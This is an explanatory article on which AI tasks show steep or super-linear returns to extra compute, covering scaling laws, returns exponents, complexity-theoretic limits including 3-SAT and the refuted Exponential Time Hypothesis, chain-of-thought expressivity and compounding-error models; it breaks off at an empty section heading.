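# Which AI Tasks Show Steep or Super-Linear Returns to Additional Compute

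## What returns to compute are and how they are measured

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making or running an AI system. Researchers count it in arithmetic operations or, for a given language model, in tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads and writes. The returns to compute are the gains in performance from using more of it. More compute usually improves performance, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the task.

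Returns to compute can differ greatly between tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six leading models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt raised the share of problems solved by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens (more than 600 times as many) added 0.3 points. The contrast is large, though both results have limitations. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it rests on only twelve problems and varied widely between models, by plus or minus 11.0 points. On HealthBench, other tools or other ways of dividing up the tokens might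 have helped more.

Returns to compute matter for forecasts of self-improvement because AI systems now do part of the research behind their successors. Whether that loop speeds up or peters out depends on how much progress each added unit of research effort produces, which economists call research returns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls it plausible that these returns are high enough for software to improve faster and faster, but describes the evidence as inconclusive. That evidence comes from complexity theory, mathematical models, comparisons of models of different sizes, controlled experiments, long historical records, case reports, economic models and observation of AI doing AI research.

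### Where the compute goes

Developers use training compute once, to make a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

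Inference compute is the computation a trained model does each time it works on a task. The amount per answer used to be fairly fixed, but reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, so they can use a great deal of compute on a hard question.

Before the final training run that produces a named model, a company uses experimental compute to test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated 22.6% and 12.3%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculation than of the spending, because chips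 sit idle more during experiments. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by the research group Epoch AI.

A developer can partly trade training compute for inference compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, gives an approximate exchange rate, in which cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute. The rate varies because larger models get more out of each token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models benefit more on easy ones. A claim about "ten times the compute" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies training or inference compute.

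### Scaling laws and the returns exponent

Researchers know the returns to pre-training best. They track them with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The more probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the lower the loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that links loss to compute, parameters or data. Some loss always remains, because text is never fully predictable. The rest falls as a power law:

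$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculated that halving the removable loss takes about 90 times the compute under the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a widely used fit from 2022. That puts $\alpha$ near 0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining removable loss.

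For a measure that goes up as models get better, the corresponding number is the returns exponent: the percentage rise in performance for each 1% rise in compute. Between two measurements, with performance $P_1$ at compute $C_1$ and $P_2$ at $C_2$, it is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\log(P_2/P_1)}{\log(C_2/C_1)}$$

Returns are super-linear when the exponent is above 1, so that doubling compute more than doubles performance. They are linear at exactly 1 and sub-linear between 0 and 1. The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, has an exponent of one half for research compute, so quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace of progress. (The half is an assumption of the model, not a measurement.)

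Under logarithmic returns, performance eventually grows more slowly than under a power law with any positive exponent. Each doubling of compute adds the same amount to performance, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. AISI found roughly this pattern in its tests of hacking ability, where each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

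| Kind of returns | 10 times the compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Super-linear (exponent 1.5) | 32 times the performance | about 32,000 times |
| Linear (exponent 1) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Sub-linear (exponent 0.5) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| Logarithmic (10 points per tenfold increase) | 10 points more | 30 points more |

For test scores, the gain in points per tenfold increase in compute is often more useful than the exponent. Returns are steep when that gain is large. McFadyen and colleagues used the same measure, with a cut-off of 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, to identify a plateau, the range in which more compute adds almost nothing.

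Measuring gains per tenfold increase in tokens can reverse a ranking. In their data, extra tokens added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and only 1.3 on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. But the token budget rose from 64,000 to 5 million on the exam and only from 7.3 million to 10 million on TerminalBench. The gain per tenfold increase is therefore about 6 points on the exam and 9 on TerminalBench, although the TerminalBench figure is rough because it is extrapolated from such a small increase in tokens.

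Returns can be steep without being super-linear. On FrontierMath, using ten times the tokens raised the score by 11.7 points. That is a steep gain, but super-linear returns would have required the share of problems solved to rise more than tenfold.

### Why the unit decides the answer

Suppose a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, and a model fails at 1 step in 100. If its error rate follows the scaling law above, 90 times the compute cuts failures to 1 in 200, and another 90 times cuts them to 1 in 400. On a test of ten-step tasks, the score rises from 90.4% to 95.1% to 97.5%. The second gain is about half the first, and the score appears to be nearing its limit.

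The same three models can also be compared by task length, the number of steps a model can complete in a row with a 50% chance of success. Task length doubles from each model to the next, from 69 to 138 to 277 steps. Fogelson and colleagues show that task length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate when errors are rare, so it keeps growing as long as the error rate keeps falling.

Leading developers have increased their compute exponentially over the years, so a task length that doubles with every 90-fold increase in compute will also grow exponentially over time. Its returns exponent is still only about 0.15, far below linear. The best-known chart of exponential growth in task length comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and measures tasks by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimates that GPT-4 completes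 4-minute tasks half the time, and that this task length has risen exponentially for the models since. METR's chart plots task length against date, so calculating a returns exponent from it requires a separate estimate of how much compute each model used.

Games have the same ambiguity. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly over time, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Elo tends to rise by a steady amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, so playing strength follows a power law in compute. If the measure is only the chance of beating a human champion, more compute brings no further returns,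 since a cheap smartphone can already do it.

So the same progress can be logarithmic in a test score, linear in Elo and exponential in task length. Measurement theory can help identify units in which "super-linear" has a definite meaning. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies a standard classification of scales to AI. A leaderboard gives only a ranking. On an interval scale, differences between scores are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. The paper's example is an ability score from item response theory, a statistical method that infers ability from the pattern of questions a test-taker gets right. Ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as training time and energy use do.

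The returns exponent compares percentage changes, so it needs a scale with a true zero, which Elo lacks. A rise from 2,000 to 2,200 is 10%, but subtracting 1,000 from every rating would make the same rise 20% without changing anyone's chances in any game. Ability scores may be even less suitable. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports an objection from some measurement specialists that any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores gives an equally valid model. If they are right, even the differences between scores depend partly on convention.

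The remaining measures include the largest instance a system can solve (such as how many numbers it can add), the number of problems it solves, and the hours of work it completes. These have a true zero and roughly equal units, although problems differ in difficulty. A fixed test also has a ceiling, so once a model solves half the problems, more compute can at most double its score. Ord compares METR's measure, which uses hours of work, to the mean time between failures used in engineering, which goes to infinity when a system stops making mistakes. A system with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test but could still lack abilities the test doesn't measure.

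Which of the passing measures to use depends on what someone wants from the system. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants fewer errors in each batch. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job at a tolerable risk of failure. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, while the second will keep benefiting from more compute.

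### Steep stretches of S-shaped curves

Most benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling, so they tend to form an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Both flat ends appeared in one of McFadyen and colleagues' cybersecurity tests, a simulated attack with 32 steps. The oldest and newest of the five models both reached a plateau, the oldest apparently because it could get no further and the newest because it was already completing most of the steps. Emergent abilities, on which smaller models score near chance and larger models score well above it, also appear in the steep middle of a curve.

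On a hypothetical test, a model scores 1%, then 20%, 70% and 95% as compute rises tenfold each time. The returns exponent is 1.3 (super-linear) for the first step, 0.54 for the second and 0.13 for the third. Over the whole thousandfold range it is 0.66, which is sub-linear. The largest gain in percentage points, from 20% to 70%, comes in the second step, where returns are already sub-linear. The first exponent is also high largely because the first score is close to zero. If that score had been 0.1% instead of 1%, the exponent would have been 2.3, with hardly any difference in what the model could do.

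The same difficulty affects forecasts of runaway growth. Ord notes that an exponential process with a small damping term that strengthens as the quantity grows looks almost exactly like a pure exponential at first, and the damping becomes obvious only near the ceiling. That ceiling could be just beyond the data or many orders of magnitude away, so we can't tell from returns measured over a finite range whether growth will explode.

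## What complexity theory says about how far extra compute goes

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with instance size (how large the given problem is). Many of its results hold however large the instance gets, so for some tasks it can show what happens beyond the range of any measurements.

### From running time to instance size

Suppose an algorithm takes $a\,n^k$ steps on an instance of size $n$, where $a$ and $k$ are constants. With enough compute for $C$ steps, the largest instance it can finish satisfies

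$$a\,n^k = C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = (C/a)^{1/k}$$

The returns exponent is therefore $1/k$. An algorithm of this kind runs in polynomial time. An exponential-time algorithm takes $a\,c^n$ steps, so the work multiplies by $c$ each time the instance grows by one. In that case

$$n = \frac{\log(C/a)}{\log c}$$

and multiplying compute by 1,000 adds $\log 1000/\log c$ to $n$, no matter how large $n$ already is. These are logarithmic returns.

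The table compares budgets of $10^{12}$ and $10^{15}$ steps, with $a$ set to 1. Its last two rows are about 3-SAT, a logic problem with $n$ yes-or-no variables.

| Steps needed | Example | Largest instance, $10^{12}$ steps | Largest instance, $10^{15}$ steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Adding two $n$-digit numbers | $10^{12}$ | $10^{15}$ | 1,000 times |
| $n^2$ | Long multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers | 1 million | 32 million | about 32 times |
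| $n^3$ | Standard multiplication of two $n$-by-$n$ matrices | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| $1.307^n$ | Best proved method for 3-SAT before October 2026 | 103 | 129 | 26 more |
| $2^n$ | 3-SAT by trying every combination | 39 | 49 | 10 more |

On exponential problems, a better algorithm can help far more than a bigger computer. With $10^{12}$ steps, switching from exhaustive search to the $1.307^n$ method raises the limit from 39 variables to 103. Exhaustive search would need about $10^{19}$ times as much compute to handle 103 variables.

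None of these rows shows super-linear returns. An algorithm that reads its whole input needs at least $n$ steps, so in the long run the instance size it can handle can't grow faster than its compute. Super-linear growth requires an algorithm that finishes without reading everything. Binary search does this on a sorted list by comparing the target with the middle entry, discarding half the list and repeating. A million entries take about 20 comparisons and a trillion take about 40, so doubling the compute squares the size of the list it can search. But someone has to sort the list first, which takes about $n \log n$ comparisons. With 1,000 times the compute needed to sort 1 million entries, you can sort about 680 million, which is slightly worse than linear.

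### P, NP and 3-SAT

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy. Nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

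A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and at least one of the three must hold. The task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula.

3-SAT is "NP-complete", meaning that a polynomial-time translation can turn any problem in NP into a 3-SAT formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore prove that P equals NP. Fortnow believes that the two classes differ, but the question was still open in December 2026. If they differ, no algorithm can have a positive returns exponent on the hardest 3-SAT formulas, because the largest formula size it can solve will eventually fall below every fixed positive power of compute.

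Progress on the worst case had been slow for decades. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an online entry on the problem, traces the record to a 1998 algorithm that goes through the variables in random order and sets each one by a forced inference if it can, and by a coin flip otherwise. Researchers have refined the method and its analysis since, most recently in July 2026, when the base fell from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578. Together, the refinements raise the number of variables within reach by well under 1%.

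### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which conjectures that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. If it is true, researchers might lower the base from 1.307, but they could never bring it arbitrarily close to 1. A thousandfold increase in compute would then never add more than some fixed number of variables to the problems we can solve, whatever the algorithm.

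AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October, and Anthropic posted a separate one the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with a shorter, human-led proof in an 18-page paper, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

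The new algorithms solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions, in time

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The factor multiplying $n$ in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the algorithm's running time eventually falls below $1.1^n$, $1.01^n$ and every other exponential with a fixed base above 1. But the factor shrinks extremely slowly. The old record of $1.307^n$ equals $2^{0.386n}$. If the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, the new factor would not drop below 0.386 until $n$ reached about $2^{560}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

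*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains that the slowness comes from how the algorithm works. Anthropic's method turns the counting of solutions into a calculation on a network in which every node is linked to every other. It merges groups of nodes, then applies the same procedure to the merged network. Each extra round squares the number of nodes the network must have and divides the exponent by a constant, about $\sqrt{2}$. Halving the exponent therefore takes two rounds and raises the number of nodes to the fourth power.

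Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's proved bound beats the best earlier algorithms for general 3-SAT only above about $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables. Tightening the analysis and changing parts of the algorithm lowered this threshold to $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$. By a further argument, the threshold can't fall below about $2^{6000}$ variables for any algorithm in a family that includes Anthropic's, so better constants alone won't make the approach usable.

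OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own parameters that the main version tries every combination for any formula with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. A version in an appendix, which achieves the bound above, does the same below $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input that large. So at any usable size, 1,000 times the compute lets OpenAI's algorithm handle 10 more variables, compared with 26 under the older $1.307^n$ bound.

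Even in theory, the result doesn't give faster algorithms for every problem in NP. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities) or subset sum (finding numbers in a list that add up to a target). The best algorithms for these still take roughly $2^n$ and $2^{n/2}$ steps, respectively, because translating either problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

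*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives a similar reason why some network problems get faster algorithms and others apparently don't. Vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network, gets one. If the chosen points must also form one connected piece, the natural translation into a formula records a neighbour for each point, which takes about $\log n$ yes-or-no variables per point in a network of $n$ points. The formula then has about $n \log n$ variables, and the extra factor of $\log n$ more than cancels the saving.

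Much of the earlier conclusion may also hold under a weaker assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. In an equivalent form, it rules out any 3-SAT algorithm that takes $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for every fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent is still almost proportional to $n$. If this hypothesis holds, the number of variables an algorithm can handle grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of compute. Even an algorithm that took $2^{n^{0.9}}$ steps, which the hypothesis rules out, would go only from 60 variables to 76 with the thousandfold increase in the table.

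The hypothesis is still only a conjecture, and ETH had looked plausible for 27 years before it was refuted in October 2026. But it is fairly clear that the refutation did not change the returns to compute on any 3-SAT problem small enough to write down.

### Why worst-case results predict practice poorly

Software already solves 3-SAT and travelling salesman problems far larger than the exponential formulas would suggest. John D. Cook's blog post *Getting some algorithmic SAT-isfaction* (2024) describes practical satisfiability problems with millions of variables. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) reports that a breakthrough around 2000 improved practical solvers by orders of magnitude, and that they have kept advancing since.

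Many of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses some values, works out what follows from them and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a new clause that rules out the combination responsible. One short clause can eliminate a very large number of assignments. Formulas that come from checking software or designing circuits have a lot of structure that this method can exploit. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm behind the ETH refutation will never beat conflict-driven clause learning.

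Satisfiability solvers have also answered research questions in mathematics. *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (Lipton, 2016) discusses how Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle a problem of Ronald Graham's. The problem asks whether the whole numbers can be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. The three researchers split the search into many smaller cases and tuned the solver for the problem.

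A worst-case bound describes the hardest instance of each size, which may be nothing like the instances people care about. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern responds to Ramez Naam's argument that rising difficulty rules out runaway growth in AI, and lists several other reasons why the theory misleads. One is that an approximate answer is often good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The largest tour Gwern cites that had been proved optimal covered 85,900 cities. Returns to compute on this problem are therefore steep for someone who wants a good route, but poor for someone trying to remove the last fraction of a percent.

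Randomisation helps when an occasional error is tolerable. If a fast randomised method misses an existing solution half the time, the chance that 20 independent runs all miss it is about one in a million. Average behaviour can also differ from the worst case. Quicksort can take about $n^2$ steps to sort some lists of $n$ items, but it is usually faster than merge sort, which never takes more than about $n \log n$ steps.

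Constant factors also matter, although complexity classes ignore them. In the formula $n = (C/a)^{1/k}$, dividing $a$ by a thousand has the same effect as multiplying the compute $C$ by a thousand. Better code and specialised chips can reduce $a$ by several orders of magnitude. A large constant can also make an algorithm with a better growth rate useless, as in the 3-SAT result, because its advantage begins only at impractically large problem sizes.

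None of this makes hard problems easy in general. Cryptographers choose problems that are hard on typical instances, and codebreaking is the one use for P = NP that Fortnow still singles out. Knowing whether P equals NP also may not settle which problems can be solved in practice. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, or the two classes might differ while solvers and neural networks still work well on the problems people actually have. Complexity theory gives a reliable returns curve for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of instance, but it is much less informative about a loosely defined task such as writing software.

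### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The theory also applies to language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that send the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token. Longer text increases the parallel work in each layer but doesn't add layers.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what this design can compute. When the numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of logic gates that grows polynomially with the input length. The gates include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

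Addition and multiplication are both in TC⁰, so a single pass isn't in principle too shallow for arithmetic. Researchers believe that some tasks lie outside TC⁰, including deciding whether a route connects two points in a network and, in general, tracking the state of a simple machine as it reads a long input. This is unproven, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even proved that TC⁰ differs from P.

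### How written reasoning steps change the limit

A chain of thought lets a model compute through more sequential steps than its fixed number of layers allows, because the model reads each token it has written before producing the next one. How much this helps depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out the main cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

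| Written steps allowed | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most, problems solvable with a memory of about $\log n$ bits |
| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal first show that the model can solve every problem in P by making it imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the model writes represents one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the model adds up all the earlier moves, looks back to the last time the machine was there and reads what it wrote. They then show that the model can't solve anything outside P with polynomially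 many tokens, because an ordinary computer can calculate each token in polynomial time and therefore all of them in polynomial time.

The construction depends on an idealised form of attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to retrieve information from earlier tokens) and on small changes to the standard design. A polynomial number of tokens can also be impractically large. A method that needs $n^3$ tokens would generate a billion for an input of length 1,000.

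A Turing machine is an inefficient model for most algorithms because it has to move along its tape to reach each piece of data. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses a model closer to a real computer, which can jump straight to any memory location. The paper proves that a chain of thought can carry out $t$ instructions of a textbook algorithm with about $t \log^2 t$ tokens when $t$ is at least as large as the input. The proof covers three transformer variants: one that gets wider as inputs grow, one that reasons in vectors instead of words, and one with an added recurrent layer.

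For such models, returns to extra tokens nearly match those to extra steps in the table at the start. They are close to linear for sorting and have an exponent near one half for an $n^2$ algorithm. Returns are lower when compute is measured in arithmetic operations, because each new token in a standard transformer attends to all the earlier ones. The total work in a very long chain therefore grows roughly as the square of the number of tokens, which would halve each exponent. Exponential problems remain exponential, so a model that tests 3-SAT assignments one at a time can handle only about three more variables with ten times the tokens.

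### Why serial tasks need longer reasoning

Some problems consist of many small pieces that a computer can handle at the same time. In others, called serial problems, each step needs the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of Sudoku. In an easy puzzle many blanks can be filled in independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A set of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Liu and colleagues argue that simulating colliding objects, making long sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are serial problems, but acknowledge that typical cases may have shortcuts and that a parallel approximation may be accurate enough.

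On serial tasks, extra compute can fail to help if it goes into many short chains of thought instead of one long one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) analyses a problem about which points in a network are connected. One sufficiently long chain can solve it, but if a widely believed conjecture about TC⁰ holds, a majority vote over polynomially many short chains does barely better than a coin flip on some networks.

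For a few tasks, researchers have proved a minimum length for the chain of thought without relying on unproven conjectures. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one earlier position. It proves that this transformer needs a chain at least proportional to the length of the input for parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s), multiplication, finding a median and finding a route through a network.

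The argument is easiest to follow for parity. If the chain is much shorter than the input, one can fix some of the input bits so that the model's answer is determined, while leaving a large share of the bits free. Flipping any free bit then changes the true parity but not the model's answer, so the model must sometimes be wrong.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the theory on a task with a known limit. The model reads a sequence of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and must name the final orientation. Guessing is right 1.7% of the time. Small transformers trained to write down the orientation after every rotation solved every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler or other text that didn't depend on them, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained to write down only some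 of the intermediate orientations never did better than guessing.

Adding layers also increased the number of rotations a model could track without a chain, though each model still had a limit: about 8 rotations with 2 layers, 30 with 4 and 110 with 8. Quadrupling the layers therefore extended the range nearly 14-fold. At a fixed input length, compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so this is a super-linear return with an exponent of about 1.9.

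The super-linear return disappears if the input gets longer along with the model's range. The work in one pass is then roughly the number of layers times the number of rotations, which rises from 16 to 880 units. The model does 55 times the work to handle 14 times the length, so length grows as about the 0.65 power of work. This estimate is based on three small models and leaves out the compute used by attention, which would lower the exponent further. The test inputs also stopped at 128 rotations, so the 8-layer figure may be slightly too low.

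### Being able to express a solution and learning it

Theorems about what a transformer can express show only that suitable parameters exist. For instance, *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes an earlier result that a two-layer transformer can compute any polynomial-size circuit in polynomially many reasoning steps. Developers still build frontier models with more than two layers. Training has to find the right parameters from examples, and it may fail even when they provably exist.

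Parity, the standard example, is in TC⁰, and some versions of the transformer can compute it in one pass, but trained transformers struggle with it on long inputs unless they write out intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity. Because changing any single bit flips the answer, only a very narrow region of parameters computes parity, and ordinary training rarely finds it. Writing down the parity so far after each bit makes every step depend on only a few tokens. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how accuracy on parity and addition grows with compute in trained models.

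Larger models don't necessarily carry out long procedures reliably either. He and colleagues gave the rotation task in words to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, it correctly answered 62% of problems with 4 rotations and 29% of those with 8. None of the Qwen3 models they tested scored above 7.5% on longer sequences, even though recording the orientation after each rotation solves the task at any length.

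In one variant of the task, a single pass can in principle give the right answer every time, however long the input, but the small models trained without a chain were right on only a quarter of sequences of length 128.

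## Mathematical models of how steady gains produce sudden abilities

Two simple mathematical models could explain why an ability such as addition can seem to appear suddenly as AI systems grow. In the compounding model, small improvements on every step multiply over a long task. In the quantization model, a network learns skills one at a time and can do a task only once it has learned the last skill the task requires.

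### Success over a chain of steps

Suppose a task takes $L$ steps, an AI gets each step right with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then

$$Q = p^L$$

A model that has a 50% chance of getting each digit right ($p = 0.5$) gets a five-digit answer fully correct only 3% of the time. This rises to 59% at $p = 0.9$ and 95% at $p = 0.99$. If only whole answers are scored, the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding, even though its accuracy per digit has less than doubled.

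Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this formula to reproduce the shape of published emergence curves. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, and found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. (Researchers dispute whether this makes emergence an artefact of scoring.)

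To bring in compute, suppose the error per step follows a power law, so that $-\ln p = B\,C^{-a}$, where $C$ is compute and $B$ and $a$ are constants. When errors are rare, $-\ln p$ is almost exactly the error rate $1-p$. The chance of completing the task becomes

$$Q = \exp\left(-L\,B\,C^{-a}\right)$$

This is an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Doubling $L$ has the same effect as dividing compute by $2^{1/a}$, so a longer task has the same curve, shifted to the right but no steeper. A long task can still look more "emergent" than a short one, because the shift may move the rise into the range of models that researchers test.

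How sudden the rise is depends only on $a$. Raising success from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error per step by a factor of about 22, which takes $22^{1/a}$ times the compute.

| Error exponent $a$ | Compute needed to go from 10% to 90% success | Compute needed to double task length | Task length after 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 850 million times | about 100 times | 1.4 times |
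| 0.5 | about 480 times | 4 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 22 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1.6 times | 32 times |

The first row uses roughly the exponent for overall loss under the Chinchilla scaling law. If errors on arithmetic steps fell that slowly, the improvement would not look sudden. So compounding can explain a jump within a tenfold or hundredfold increase in compute only if errors on that kind of step fall much faster than the average loss on text.

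The formula also gives the score's returns exponent, $a \ln(1/Q)$. The score has super-linear returns when this exponent is above 1, which happens only when $Q$ is below $e^{-1/a}$. That threshold is 37% when $a = 1$, but when $a = 0.15$ it is 0.13%, and scores below that are too low for most tests to distinguish from zero.

### When task length grows faster than compute

If $H$ is the task length at 50% success, setting $p^H = 0.5$ gives

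$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.693}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.9$ this is about 7 steps, at 0.99 it is 69 and at 0.999 it is 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula for any required success rate by replacing 0.5 with that rate. Substituting the power law for $-\ln p$ gives

$$H = \frac{0.693}{B}\,C^{a}$$

The returns exponent for task length is therefore $a$, so returns are super-linear only if $a$ is above 1. If errors fall slowly with compute, compounding doesn't make returns super-linear.

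A benchmark can provide an estimate of $a$. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted scores on twelve benchmarks with

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests they first adjusted the scores for guessing. This is the same curve as the compounding model's, with $A = LB$ and $\alpha = a$. If the model's assumptions hold and the questions need similar numbers of steps, a benchmark's fitted $\alpha$ is therefore the exponent for task length, and nobody has to count the steps.

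Krajewski and colleagues used the formula to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, and its predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula did almost as well, with an average error of 2.5 points, so the good fit is only weak evidence for compounding.

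A measured $a$ above 1 would show that task length has super-linear returns for that kind of step, over the range of compute tested. A value below 1 would show that it does not, unless one of the model's other assumptions fails. The exponent for overall loss can't be used to tell which is true, because overall loss is an average over all the training text. The exponent for inference compute also has to be measured separately. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues found that $-\ln Q$ also falls as a power law in the number of attempts, if one success is enough. The fall was steeper for models with more training compute.

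### Errors that cluster and errors that get repaired

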